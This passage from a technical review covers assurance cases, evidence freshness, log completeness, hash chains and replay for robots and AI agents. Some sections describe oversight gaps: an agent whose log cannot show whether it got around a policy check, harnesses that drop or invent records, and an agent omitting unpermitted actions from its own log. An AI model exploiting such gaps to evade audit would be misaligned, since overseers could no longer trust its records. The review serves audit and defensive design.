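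Some frameworks report a score for each claim. In the Eclipse Foundation's *Trustable Compliance Report*, scores from 0 to 1 represent the organisation's confidence in each statement. An unreviewed item scores zero, and an item whose link to its parent is marked as suspect contributes zero to the parent's score. The documentation of score-json, a software library that uses the same framework, describes a slightly different calculation, in which the parent's score depends only on the items without suspect links.

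Suppose a parent's score is the plain average of three items that each score 0.9, and the link to one of them becomes suspect. Counting that item as zero lowers the parent's score to 0.6, but leaving it out keeps the score at 0.9, so the developer is not penalized for letting evidence go stale.

### Checks between the case and the engineering models

Step 6 works only if the artifacts contain something that a program can compare. *Checkable Safety Cases*, by Cârlan, Petrișor and colleagues, replaces the free text in parts of a GSN argument with typed claims that point to entries in the engineers' own models. A "hazard mitigation" goal, for instance, has to point to an entry in the hazard list. When an engineer edits that entry, the program can identify which claim to check. The rest of the case can be ordinary prose, which the program doesn't check.

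Their example is a system that drives a car through city intersections and then returns control to the driver. One of its safety goals, SG02, is to detect vulnerable road users and the layout of the road, among other things. It has the rating ASIL D, the strictest of the four safety levels for road vehicles. Engineers derived more detailed requirements from SG02, and the checks respond to changes in them:

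| Criterion | Change by an engineer | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| References exist | Deletes FSR02.3, on detecting potholes and small objects | A claim points to a requirement that no longer exists |
| The argument is complete | Adds FSR02.12, after choosing cameras for short-range sensing | No claim covers the new requirement |
| Traces are correct | Adds FSR01.1, which has no link to SG02 | The requirement can't help to support SG02 |
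| Safety levels divide correctly | Adds a requirement whose level doesn't fit with the others | Together, the requirements don't meet level D |
| Refinement is correct | Changes "medium range zone" to "long range zone" | Engineers must verify the design again |

More generally, the evidence must reflect the current system and its surroundings, and the assumptions about the operational design domain must still hold.

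The completeness check has a simple logical form. Let R be the list of requirements attached to a strategy s. The program confirms that

∀ r ∈ R, ∃ g such that s → g, g is a "requirement satisfaction" goal, and g points to r.

In words, every requirement on the list has its own claim beneath the strategy. The check for hazards works the same way, with the hazard list as R. It catches a hazard that the engineers identified and then left out of the argument, but it can't catch one they never thought of, because that hazard isn't in R.

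The program also can't judge whether the car can safely drive over a pothole, so an engineer has to. The engineers deleted the requirement about potholes because detecting potholes and small objects hindered the system's performance. The program correctly warns about the broken link, and the easiest way to clear the warning is to delete the claim as well. The case is then consistent again, but it no longer addresses potholes unless an entry in the hazard list still requires it to.

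Cârlan and colleagues built a tool, FASTEN.Safe, that automatically checks for five kinds of change: deletions, additions, edits to requirements or designs, edits to safety levels, and edits to traces. They had not yet automated the comparison with the operational design domain. An earlier tool, MMINT-A, flags every part of the case linked to a changed item, which Cârlan and colleagues consider too cautious. FASTEN.Safe warns only when a particular kind of change affects a particular kind of claim, which should reduce false alarms. The researchers demonstrate this with an example but don't count the false alarms avoided or the real problems missed.

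A bigger obstacle is that the method needs models of the hazards, requirements and design. Many companies, especially those with older products, keep this information in text documents spread across several tools, some of which have no open interface.

### Valid files in a contradictory package

Tengjiao Liu's *Beyond Object Validation* describes a failure of these relations in DRSS, one of Liu's systems. DRSS produces research reports together with the scores and certificates that support them. In July 2026, a batch passed all its automated checks. Its ledger, which records how the research did on each criterion, supported a score of 60 and a failed certificate. The certificate correctly showed those results, but the report showed a score of 100 and a top rating called "Gold Path".

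Each file was valid on its own, because a report can validly contain a score of 100 and a certificate can validly record a fail. A consistency audit also missed the contradiction between them. Liu traces the problem to several weaknesses, including software that matched related items by list position or similar wording instead of stable identifiers, and tests that examined individual functions without opening the final report and manifest together.

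Liu's remedy is to treat the whole release as a graph G. Its nodes v₁ to vₙ are the artifacts, and its edges are relations such as "supports" or "summarises". The release conforms if

ReleaseConform(G) = [C₁(v₁) ∧ … ∧ Cₙ(vₙ)] ∧ [R₁(G) ∧ … ∧ Rₖ(G)] ∧ Publishable(G).

The symbol ∧ means "and". Each C tests one artifact against its own format, and each R tests a required relation, such as "the report's score equals the certificate's score". The final term concerns publication, where Liu's rules require the publisher to freeze the package, verify it again and then release exactly those bytes. Any change after the freeze restarts the process.

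In the DRSS case, every C is true, but the R that compares the two scores is false, so the release fails. The validator recomputes the decision from the ledger and the scoring policy by a separate route, rather than relying on the announced result. It gets a fail with 60 points and blocks the report. The publisher may still release the ledger and the failed certificate as a smaller package with its own manifest.

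Liu also forbids high scores from making up for failed mandatory checks. If g₁ to gₘ are the mandatory checks, q is a quality score and θ is the lowest acceptable score, then

Accept(G) = [g₁(G) ∧ … ∧ gₘ(G)] ∧ [q(G) ≥ θ].

DRSS had broken this rule too, giving a 100-point rating to a package with four gaps and no completed dossiers. The hospital robot's developer could make the same mistake by averaging the scores of the six required items. Five perfect items and one missing log would average 83 out of 100, enough to pass a threshold of 80. Under Liu's rule, the missing log would block the case whatever the average.

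The formula comes with a guarantee: if a release conforms, it contains none of the faults that the rules cover. The guarantee depends on four conditions:

- The manifest declares every artifact and relation needed to detect those faults.
- The validator applies the rules correctly.
- The hash and signature methods work as specified.
- The published bytes are identical to the verified bytes.

Liu calls this a target, not a theorem. It doesn't cover faults that nobody declared, a poor scoring method, or an error shared by the generator and the validator. The first condition is probably the hardest to meet, because somebody must think of each relation in advance. A developer can also make it easy for a package to pass by declaring very few relations.

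There is little evidence so far about how well the approach works. The rules come from three of Liu's own systems and haven't yet been compared with simpler checks. The planned comparison will use 40 to 60 separate faults, with at least a fifth reserved for a blind test, and will include a system from outside Liu's organisation. One line of code comparing the two scores would have caught the DRSS contradiction, so the comparison needs to show whether the full set of rules catches enough other faults to justify the work of writing it.

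### Finding what a change has made stale

Rerunning every test and proof after a change may take days for a large system. The developer would save time by rerunning only those that the change affects, provided that a program can identify them.

Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, tried this on automated valet parking. The driver leaves the car in a drop-off zone, and the car finds its own way to a free space. The main requirement is that it must not collide with a pedestrian unless its speed is zero. The team wrote the argument in Datalog, a logic language whose rules state that a conclusion holds if certain conditions do. In simplified form, the top rule is:

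parking system is safe ← requirements are in order ∧ components are safe ∧ whole system is safe

The Evidential Tool Bus works through these conditions and calls outside tools for the lowest-level evidence. It stores the resulting files under their hashes and returns either the finished set of claims or the step that failed.

When an engineer changes a requirement, the Evidential Tool Bus always reruns the four goals that use the requirements directly, including the one that translates them into formal specifications. Five more goals depend on the results of those four and may not need rerunning if the results stay the same. For example, if the engineer only corrected the wording and the formal specification is unchanged, the tool can reuse the earlier checks of the car's components.

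The demonstration included one testing tool, OpenSBT, which searches for situations in which the car fails and provides those failures as evidence. The connecting code that the team printed adds the testing claim to the database once OpenSBT has produced its files, without checking how many failures they contain. The claim therefore shows only that someone ran the tests, but it supports a goal about the system's safety. Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish whether further failures exist. They call their experience preliminary and give no measurements of time saved or of stale evidence missed.

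*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, November 2025) presents a plugin that generates a GSN argument from the results of PRISM, a tool for probabilistic models. Engineers write the properties they want to check in a file. Each time they save it, the plugin runs PRISM and regenerates the argument, with one goal for each property. The paper demonstrates the plugin on a model of a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot visits four points, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops when it passes a higher one.

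The plugin responds only when someone saves a property file. If an engineer changed the robot's battery use in the model but not the properties, the old results would stay in the argument until someone saved the property file again. To avoid stale evidence, the plugin has to respond to changes in everything the result depends on.

Regeneration also copies any mistake in a property into the case. One property is supposed to guarantee that warning-level radiation always puts the robot into its cautious mode. The formula is P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 ∧ sw = 1)], where F means "at some point". It requires only that, with probability 1, the robot is at some point in cautious mode while radiation is at the warning level. A robot that responded to the first warning and ignored the second would satisfy it.

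Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design stage of a framework that is also meant to cover operation and later updates. Engineers still link results from RoboChart by hand and add the labels for future monitoring after the plugin has generated the argument. They report the results of checking the robot's model, but they don't measure how much work the plugin saves.

### Claims that expire when the code changes

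*Assay* stores a hash with each claim, so a program can check whether the claim is current without tracking every edit. Deciding what the hash should cover is difficult. Suppose a test shows that the robot's stopping module works, and that module uses a separate braking module. If the hash covers only the stopping module, the claim will still look current after someone rewrites the braking module. If it covers all the robot's software, adding an icon to the display will make the claim stale.

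Tiwari and colleagues use a hash of the module and everything it depends on, directly or indirectly. For a module m that depends on modules d₁ to dₖ, the calculation is

cone(m) = H(contents of m, cone(d₁), …, cone(dₖ)),

where H is the hash function. Modules that depend on each other in a circle share one hash. A change to the braking module alters its own hash, and then the hash of the stopping module and of everything else that uses it. The display's hash stays the same. The team gives short proofs that a claim goes stale exactly when something it depends on has changed, as long as the program has found all the dependencies.

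To measure how much work this saves, the team edited four randomly chosen modules in each of five public code repositories and counted the claims that needed rechecking. They repeated this 100 times for each repository. With a single hash of the whole repository, any edit would require rechecking every claim.

| Repository | Modules | Claims rechecked with *Assay*'s hash | Claims rechecked if the hash covers one module | Necessary rechecks missed by the one-module hash |
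|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastAPI | 195 | 7.9% | 2.1% | 22.7% |
| Express | 35 | 16.6% | 11.4% | 27.8% |
| Axum | 90 | 66.3% | 4.4% | 67.6% |
| Flask | 16 | 66.7% | 25.0% | 45.7% |
| Gin | 7 | 81.9% | 57.1% | 29.3% |

The savings vary greatly, and the FastAPI figure is probably too optimistic for everyday work. Most of FastAPI's modules are small documentation examples, so a random edit usually lands on one of those, but developers don't edit at random. The core module changed most often in the previous 90 days, and one edit to it makes the claims about 177 of the 195 modules stale.

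The team also tested the final approval step with 12 scripted scenarios on a small project. The step approved the three honest changes and blocked the nine in which a developer cheated or lacked valid evidence. In one blocked scenario, the developer broke the code, replaced the test that would have caught the fault and got a careless reviewer's approval. The step still blocked the change because fewer tests had run than before. These results are encouraging, but the same people designed the checks and the cheating, and no AI agent took part.

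The program finds most dependencies by searching the code for import statements, so it can miss a module that the software loads another way while running. A claim that depends on that module would then still be marked "fresh" after the module changed. Updates to outside libraries can cause the same problem, which is a good reason to compare lock files as well.

### When the world changes and the files do not

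None of these methods would detect worn tyres on the hospital robot, because tyre wear doesn't change any files. Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, address this by evaluating parts of the case while the system runs. They attach a small test program to each artifact, and their tool, ACME, runs these programs whenever someone evaluates the case. Their main example is an autonomous underwater vehicle.

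One test reads a spreadsheet of failure rates for the power supply of the vehicle's proximity sensor. It calculates

SPFM = 1 − (dangerous failure rate not covered by a safety mechanism) / (total failure rate of safety-related parts).

In the team's spreadsheet excerpt, the uncovered rate is 8.5 failures per billion hours out of a total of 129. The result is about 0.93, above the target of 0.9. This result relies on a safety mechanism that catches 99% of memory faults. If an engineer lowered that figure to 90%, the result would fall to about 0.86 and ACME would flag the evidence at the next evaluation.

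The team asked three engineers to develop two subsystems, each using a different method:

| Method | Power supply unit | Navigation unit |
|---|---|---|
| Text documents, by hand | 505 minutes | 1,143 minutes |
| General modelling tools | 262 minutes | 502 minutes |
| ACME | 87 minutes | 105 minutes |

The differences are large, even though the engineer working by hand didn't do the steps for live evaluation. But only one person used each method, so some of the difference may be due to the people. The times also don't measure the quality of the resulting cases. In a separate test, ACME took 4.1 seconds to evaluate the largest real collection of models, with 5,689 elements. It evaluated a collection a thousand times larger in 48.3 seconds and ran out of memory on the next one.

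For live evaluation, a program copies sensor readings into a model, and ACME tests them every 50 milliseconds. If a reading falls outside its permitted range, that part of the case becomes invalid, and the vehicle can respond, for example by stopping. The hospital robot could use the same method to compare its measured deceleration at each stop with the 1.0 metre per second squared that its proof assumes. Wei and colleagues used simulated readings because the vehicle wasn't ready for operational trials. They don't report how many faults the live checks caught or how many false alarms they raised.

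The printed test checks six values for the nearest obstacle. The relative distances must lie between −50 and 50, the depth between −10 and 0, and the three velocities between −5 and 5. Before the vehicle starts, the model holds zero for all six, which is within every range. If the sensor never sent a reading, the test would keep passing 20 times a second. The model also has a time stamp, initially set to −1, but the test doesn't check it. Adding a limit on the age of the reading would detect this failure.

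## What must the logs contain for a claim to be decidable?

A checker can confirm that a log is present, unaltered and current but still be unable to decide a claim because the log lacks a necessary fact. Developers therefore need to know which claims they will make before they choose what to record. For example, if a hospital robot's log doesn't record when the robot detected a person, nobody can recover that time later.

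### One missing field

Suppose the robot's developer adopts the rule that the robot must come to rest within 1.5 seconds of detecting a person. The log has an entry for every stop:

| Stop | Wheels at rest | Speed before braking | Gap to nearest object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 211 | 10:14:03.2 | 1.0 m/s | 62 cm |
| 212 | 10:31:47.9 | 0.9 m/s | 8 cm |
| 213 | 10:52:20.5 | 1.0 m/s | 71 cm |

The log for stop 211 would be the same whether the sensors detected the person at 10:14:02.0 or at 10:14:01.0. In the first case, the robot took 1.2 seconds and obeyed the rule. In the second, it took 2.2 seconds and broke the rule. A program that reads only the log therefore can't determine whether the robot obeyed the rule, even if the log has many more entries of the same kind.

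In *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a program that checks one action against a rule can return "comply", "violate" or "undecidable". The paper states as a proposition that the verdict is undecidable if the rule needs a field that the log doesn't preserve for any of the relevant steps, however many events the log holds.

The proof is short. Deciding the rule requires every field in F. If one of those fields appears in none of the relevant entries, R doesn't contain all of F, so nobody can decide the rule from the log. Nian and colleagues call this "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from their definition of decidable. In practice, though, if the log's format omits even one required field, the rule can't be decided for any run.

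The log must also contain the field for each stop being checked. If the robot had recorded a detection time only for stop 213, R would contain the field, but stop 211 would remain undecidable.

The definition is also too strict for rules with several parts. Suppose the robot must stop within 1.5 seconds and also leave a gap of at least 30 cm. At stop 212 it left 8 cm, so it broke the rule whatever the detection time was. The proposition would still make the verdict undecidable because one required field is missing. *AGENTEVAL* (Gao, 2026), a system for assessing software agents, handles this better, because one established violation is enough for a negative verdict, while a positive verdict needs evidence that the agent met every obligation. A developer who prefers the stricter definition can get the same result by splitting the rule in two.

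### Choosing the fields

The right fields depend on the claim:

| Claim about a stop | Fields needed | Can the log above settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot left at least 30 cm | Gap at rest | Yes |
| It came to rest within 1.5 seconds of detecting a person | Detection time, time at rest | No |
| It was inside its operational design domain | Location, speed, lighting, state of the floor | No |
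| It was running build c41e | Build hash | No |

Nian and colleagues measure logs by action coverage and record fidelity. Action coverage is the fraction of relevant actions that appear in the log. Record fidelity is the average fraction of necessary fields retained for each recorded action. If a full entry for a stop needs a detection time, a time at rest, a speed and a gap, the robot's log has 100% coverage and 75% fidelity. Even with these scores, the timing rule is undecidable at every stop.

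Logs must also record the context of an action, such as blocked attempts and approvals. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. Earlier, it had tried to send a different email, a policy check had blocked it, and a person had approved the rewritten version. If the log holds only the query and the final email, the run looks routine, and an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the policy.

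Published formats can also leave claims undecidable. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a signed record of how coding agents produced a change. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, a software company, and report no use of the design. The record is meant to let an operator find out which model affected a change and whether a person reviewed it, but the lists of models and reviewers are optional, so a valid record can leave both questions undecidable. A missing list of reviewers could mean that nobody reviewed the change or that nobody recorded the review. It would be safer to make both lists mandatory and require an explicit "none" where a list is empty.

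### Missing information is not a violation

A checker that treats missing fields as failures can reject many runs that met the requirements. Gao recorded 192 runs in which AI agents handled simulated retail requests, and checked the order status, the returned items and the refund method in each. The agents met the requirements for all three in 187 runs. Gao then removed the required fields from copies of the records. A basic checker marked all 192 as failures, while one that first checked whether the records were complete returned "unknown" for all of them.

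In another test, Gao withheld the fields from only 96 of the 192 records. The other 96 contained 92 successes and four failures. The overall success rate could therefore be anywhere from 47.9% (92/192), if every unknown run failed, to 97.9% (188/192), if every one succeeded. That range includes the true rate, 97.4%, but is too wide to be very useful.

Leaving unknown runs out of the success rate can be badly misleading when their missing records differ from the rest. For example, a robot that loses power when it hits something will tend to lose the most important log entries, those recording the collision. Here, leaving out the unknown runs would have given 92 successes out of 96, or 95.8%, which is nearly right.

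### From one stop to every stop

The developer also wants to make claims about the robot's behaviour beyond stop 211. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) extends the method from single actions to claims about all of them. Before anyone looks at the evidence, the claim has to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the required records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "Our robot is safe" doesn't meet these requirements. "In March, on build c41e, the robot came to rest within 1.5 seconds every time it detected a person" is much closer, but the developer still has to name the records and the decision rule.

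The verdict is "contradicted" if the records establish that at least one action covered by the claim broke the policy. It is "supported" if they show that every such action was recorded and complied with the policy. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.

Zhao works through a firm's claim that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The policy covers emails with attachments and requires a grant, which is a permission issued by a separate authorization server. A person must have approved the grant before the email is sent, and the grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash.

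| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| The agent's settings include an approval step | Undecidable: settings don't show what the agent sent |
| The agent's log, the server's log and the mail gateway's log agree about an email | That email complied |
| The gateway delivered an email that a user had confirmed in the agent's chat window, but the server's complete log has no grant | The email broke the policy, so the claim is contradicted |
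| Another email has no recorded grant, but the server lost its log for that hour | Undecidable for that email |
| The gateway's log shows four emails, and the agent's signed log shows three | Undecidable for the fourth, because a person may have used the same account |

The auditor finds no grant in the third and fourth rows, but this counts as a violation only in the third, where the server's log is complete. Zhao constructed these records to teach the method and hasn't tested it on real ones.

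A claim about every action is much harder to support than to contradict. Suppose an auditor has only the agent's own log and must check the claim that the agent obeyed the policy throughout March. The log would be the same whether the agent took only permitted actions or also sent one email without a grant and did not record it. A rule that returned "supported" would be wrong in the second case, so no reliable rule can return it from that log alone. Zhao's proof assumes that the agent can omit actions but not invent them, and that independent writers such as the mail gateway are accurate.

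### A second record

The hospital robot's log has a coverage problem because the robot can't record a person it failed to detect. The log might support the claim that the robot stopped whenever it detected somebody, but the original claim was that it stops when a person steps out in front of it. The log omits the most dangerous cases, in which the sensors missed the person altogether.

A corridor camera could provide the second record, which the developer would compare with the robot's log. A person who appears on camera but not in the log suggests a missed detection or a lost entry. A logged detection with nobody on camera may be a false alarm. The camera and robot need synchronised clocks, since a two-second error would invalidate a check of a 1.5-second interval. The claim remains undecidable in corridors without cameras, so the developer should either install them or narrow the claim.

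Software agents usually have no such second record. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 frameworks for running agents. In every one, only the harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools, wrote the record. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, the records of 19 of 28 runs lacked calls that the model had made, yet each looked complete.

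Dai and colleagues noticed this because they had kept their own ledger of the messages outside the harness. In a test with 66 altered records and 84 clean ones, comparing the records with the ledger exposed 64 of the alterations and raised no false alarms. They made the alterations themselves, but they had fixed the comparison rules before the records existed.

### How a hash chain works

A second record helps only if nobody can quietly edit both. Nian and colleagues grade protection against editing on four levels:

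| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| None | Anyone with access can change an entry without trace |
| Append-only | The system doesn't allow anyone to delete or reorder entries |
| Hash-chained | Each entry's hash also covers the previous hash, so a change breaks the later links |
| Signed | A secret key produces a signature, which outsiders can check without relying on the original system |

Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the formula for one such chain:

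hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ).

Here eᵢ is the entry in a fixed format, hᵢ is its hash, and ‖ means that the program joins the two pieces before hashing them.

SHA-256 is impractical to compute by hand, but a toy hash shows the principle. It starts at 11. For each stop, it multiplies the previous hash by 3, adds the gap in centimetres and keeps the last two digits. Suppose someone changes the recorded gap at stop 212 from 8 cm to 48 cm.

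| Stop | Original gap | Original hash | Edited gap | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 211 | 62 | 3 × 11 + 62 = 95 | 62 | 95 |
| 212 | 8 | 3 × 95 + 8 = 293, keep 93 | 48 | 3 × 95 + 48 = 333, keep 33 |
| 213 | 71 | 3 × 93 + 71 = 350, keep 50 | 71 | 3 × 33 + 71 = 170, keep 70 |

If the editor changes only the gap, the checker computes 33 for stop 212 and finds 93 in the log. If the editor also replaces the 93 with 33, the checker computes 70 for stop 213 and finds 50. An editor who replaces both hashes gets a chain that passes. To catch that, the hospital could keep its own copy of the final hash, 50, or the robot could sign the hash with a key that the editor doesn't have. (The toy method has only 100 possible hashes, so an editor could easily find a different gap that gives the same one. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to do this.)

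Deleting stop 213 is even easier, because the first two entries still form a valid chain and nothing in it shows that there was a third. Entries can also disappear without any dishonesty. Shaw tested a service that records whether an agent may carry out each action, with its database set to confirm entries before they were safely on disk. When Shaw crashed the database in five runs, it lost seven decisions that the service had already sent out, but every chain still passed.

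The levels can be treated as a ranking only if each one keeps the protections of those below it. A hash chain alone doesn't stop someone from deleting the newest entries, which an append-only log is supposed to prevent. If the robot signs each entry without chaining them, someone can remove one and leave the other signatures valid. The developer should both chain and sign the entries, and regularly give the latest hash to someone outside the company.

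### What a signature does not show

Like a plain hash, a signature doesn't show that an entry was true when the robot wrote it. If a faulty sensor measures 62 cm when the real gap is 26 cm, the robot will sign the wrong figure and the signature will be valid. Dai and colleagues made a harness omit a reply from its own record in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others, and the hash chain passed verification in all 28. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that their signed records have the same limit, and add that a signature doesn't show that the signer included every relevant fact.

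Nor can signing a log in April rule out that someone edited it in March, as Nian and colleagues point out.

An accurate record of a decision also doesn't show that the action happened. Shaw's service logs each decision before sending it to the agent. In the main tests, 4,548 decisions arrived after the agent's two-second deadline and 287 requests got no answer, but the log contained a decision in all these cases. An auditor who read "allowed" as "done" would have counted actions that may never have happened. For the same reason, the robot should log the brake command and the moment the wheels stop as separate entries.

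Even intact files may not be the right evidence. Gao made 48 altered versions of assessment records, and a check of the hashes alone accepted 36 of them. Those 36 had intact contents but no longer matched the assessment in some respect, such as the specification or the random seed. Each log entry therefore needs to identify the configuration and run it belongs to, as well as the build hash.

### How far agent software has come

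Nian and colleagues present three sets of measurements, all made with their own tools. In the first, their program Agent Audit scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and reported 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from a language model. The researchers argue that such systems are unlikely to keep trustworthy records. This evidence is indirect, since a project can have security holes and good logs, or the reverse. Raw counts can also include many false positives. When the group scanned another project, OpenClaw, with a later version of Agent Audit, it classified 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives.

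Aegis checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. Users would hardly notice this, because language models often take between one and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that the team had selected and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It records which agent made a call, but only part of the chain of people and agents behind the call.

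The third, *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026), describes how an auditor who has lost the logs can estimate which agent wrote each passage of a shared text. While each agent writes, a secret key slightly shifts the probabilities of its words, and an auditor who holds the keys can later look for the resulting patterns. With four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test that removed every agent identifier, the figure was 22% to 24%, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods.

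That is much better than nothing, but too unreliable for assigning blame. It also works only if the developer set up the keys before the agents wrote the text. It cannot recover the robot's detection time or show that a person approved an email, because those fields left no trace to analyze.

### What vehicle recorders store

An event data recorder, one of two kinds of recorder in road vehicles, stores the vehicle's motion around a crash. Under the European rules for cars and vans, published on EUR-Lex, the recording leaves out the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time. This protects privacy, but without other information an investigator would struggle to match the recording with a street camera's footage.

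Automated vehicles also have a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the talks on international vehicle rules, and its *DSSAD guidance document* calls for time-stamped records of events, such as the driver switching on the automated feature or the vehicle leaving its operational design domain. Around a trigger such as a collision, the system must also store continuous motion and sensor data. TRL, a British transport research organisation, compares the DSSAD to an aircraft's black box. The DSSAD's records show whether the automated system was in control, when an emergency manoeuvre began and whether the vehicle asked a person to take over.

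Time-stamped events alone could leave the same gap as the hospital robot's log, because the start of an emergency manoeuvre doesn't show when the car detected the pedestrian. The continuous data could fill that gap if it includes detected objects. According to UNECE's *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026), the responsible expert group approved definitions for detected objects in February. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a correction from April, would make images mandatory from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it. An investigator could then check the images for a pedestrian the software had missed.

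But the recorder saves these details only around triggers. If a car narrowly passes a pedestrian without detecting her or braking, there may be no trigger and so no images. Such a recorder works well for investigating one collision, and its data could contradict a claim that the car always brakes in time, but can't support that claim for all the pedestrians the car passed. The UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2022) describes a broader approach, with a minimum set of data for analysing how road users interact over space and time, partly to detect near misses.

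Robot developers often choose what to record. The Robot Operating System, a widely used software framework, includes a tool that saves the message streams the user selects. If a developer records the wheel data but not the person detector's output, the recording can't be used to check the timing rule.

### What fuller logs cost

Recording decisions safely takes time. Shaw's service waits until each decision is on disk before answering, and refuses to answer if it can't record it. In 70 runs with crashes and other injected faults, covering 155,946 requests, the log contained every decision the service returned. But writing the entry took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load, and one customer organisation could sustain a median of only 58.5 decisions a second. Shaw made all the measurements on one laptop, so a larger server may do better. Aegis's 8.3-millisecond delay isn't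 directly comparable, because its listed components don't include waiting for the disk.

The storage needed depends mainly on whether the developer keeps images. Suppose the robot works 12 hours a day and its video takes up half a megabyte per second. Recording continuously takes 21.6 gigabytes a day. Keeping only the 14 seconds around each of 200 stops takes 1.4 gigabytes, but it discards the video of occasions when the robot should have stopped and didn't. Text entries for the same stops would take up well under a megabyte, so there is little reason to omit detection times to save space.

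Privacy is harder, especially in a hospital. Zhao recommends that the second record keep only the fields needed for the decision, with limits on access and retention. The corridor camera could store the time and position of each person and discard the images, but then nobody could check whether it had counted correctly. Another option is to keep the data and restrict access to it. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* requires the vehicle's display to provide data on switching the automated feature on and off, but restricts access to the time stamps, which remain available to an authorised investigator.

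Redaction can conflict with integrity. European rules on EUR-Lex are meant to protect crash data against manipulation and also allow its anonymisation. In a simple hash chain, deleting a patient's name from an entry changes the hash and looks like tampering. The developer can avoid this by hashing each field separately and building the chain from those hashes, then deleting the name but keeping its hash. But someone could still recover the name by hashing the name of every patient in the hospital and looking for a match. The program can prevent this by adding a long random number to the name before hashing it, and deleting the number along with the name. Nian and colleagues list related techniques as promising, but they haven't established which ones preserve enough detail for an audit.

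Some claims can be decided only if the log contains sensitive information. To show that the robot stops for people in wheelchairs, the log must record that a person was using one, which may reveal something about that person's health. The developer can leave out the person's name, face and room number, but must keep the record of the wheelchair.

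## What does replay status mean, and how is it determined?

A run's replay status is whether, and how closely, someone can reproduce the run or a decision made in it from what the developer kept. A log with the right fields lets other people repeat part of a run, but how much they can repeat varies, so an assurance case should give the replay status of each run. People use "replay" for at least three different activities, and success in one is weak evidence of success in the others.

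### Three things called replay

At stop 212, the hospital robot came to rest 8 cm from the nearest object, although its rule requires 30 cm. Someone could replay that stop in three ways:

| Kind | What happens | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Record replay | A program reads the logged gap, applies the 30 cm rule and gets "violation" again | The verdict follows from the records |
| System re-run | The robot, or its software in a simulator, meets the same situation again | Whether the system behaves the same way under the recorded conditions |
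| Counterfactual replay | Engineers re-run the stop with one recorded condition changed, such as the speed before braking | Whether that condition made a difference |

Record replay takes few resources and can be exact. It can expose a miscalculated verdict, but it doesn't detect a wrong sensor reading, because the robot doesn't move. It also depends on how the files are organized. In *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), a study of AI agents that develop trading strategies, researchers tested 44 run records in three forms. They could replay the decision in all 44 when the files were linked and arranged by stage of work, but in none when they had the same files without that arrangement or only the final files.

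In a system re-run, the system must make its decisions again. *Cam2Sim* (2026) describes software that rebuilds recorded drives in a simulator. In one mode, the car follows its recorded path frame by frame, which is useful for inspecting the scene but doesn't test the driving software. In the other mode, the driving software steers the car.

Even then, the other road users may only be following the recording. *DriveE2E* (2025) lists this as a limitation of its own driving benchmark. If a new version of the software brakes earlier than the old one, a recorded cyclist will ride into the back of the car. According to *AETHER* (2026), evaluation by log replay systematically counts collisions caused by the simulation as faults of the driving software. The hospital robot's developer would have the same problem with a recorded nurse who walks behind the robot and doesn't react to it.

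### Running the code again with recorded answers

Software agents often rely on a model that another company hosts and may have changed since the original run. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) describes a recorder for agent runs and treats resending an old prompt to such a model a month later as a new experiment. One alternative is to rerun the agent's code with the model's recorded answers. The software in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) hashes each request to the model and returns the stored answer when the same request comes up during replay.

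This falls between record replay and a full re-run. It can show that the code around the model takes the same steps when it gets the same answers, but not what the model would answer today. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) gives four conditions for relying on it:

- The task, starting state, code and settings are fixed.
- The agent's internal steps always give the same result from the same state and input.
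- The record includes every outside answer and scheduling decision that affected the run.
- The replay program returns a stored answer only after checking that the request and its position in the run match.

The model itself can be as random as it likes, because nobody calls it.

NovaFabric's version stops with an error if the code makes a request that has no recorded answer or leaves a recorded answer unused. An operator can choose a permissive mode that notes the mismatch and continues, but some unsupported model calls then go to the live provider. Because a permissive replay may be partly a new run, the replay status should name the mode. A mode's name may not show whether it executes anything, however. Three of NovaFabric's five replay modes execute nothing, including "exact", which only reports whether the run has the seeds and fixed environment that exact replay would need.

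### Changing one condition

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that reading the finished log, a common way to explain an agent's failure, can't distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanies failure. It cites an earlier study of 150 runs that classed poor verification as a type of failure but also found it often in successful runs. To find out whether poor verification caused a failure, someone has to change the verification and see whether the run still fails.

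*ReplayRCA* (2026) restores a failed run to the state just before a chosen step, substitutes a different action, and lets the same agent continue several times. It also runs a placebo, in which the agent repeats its original action. If the agent succeeds in seven of ten continuations with the new action and four of ten with the original, the new action accounts for about three successes in ten, because the agent sometimes succeeds even after repeating its original action.

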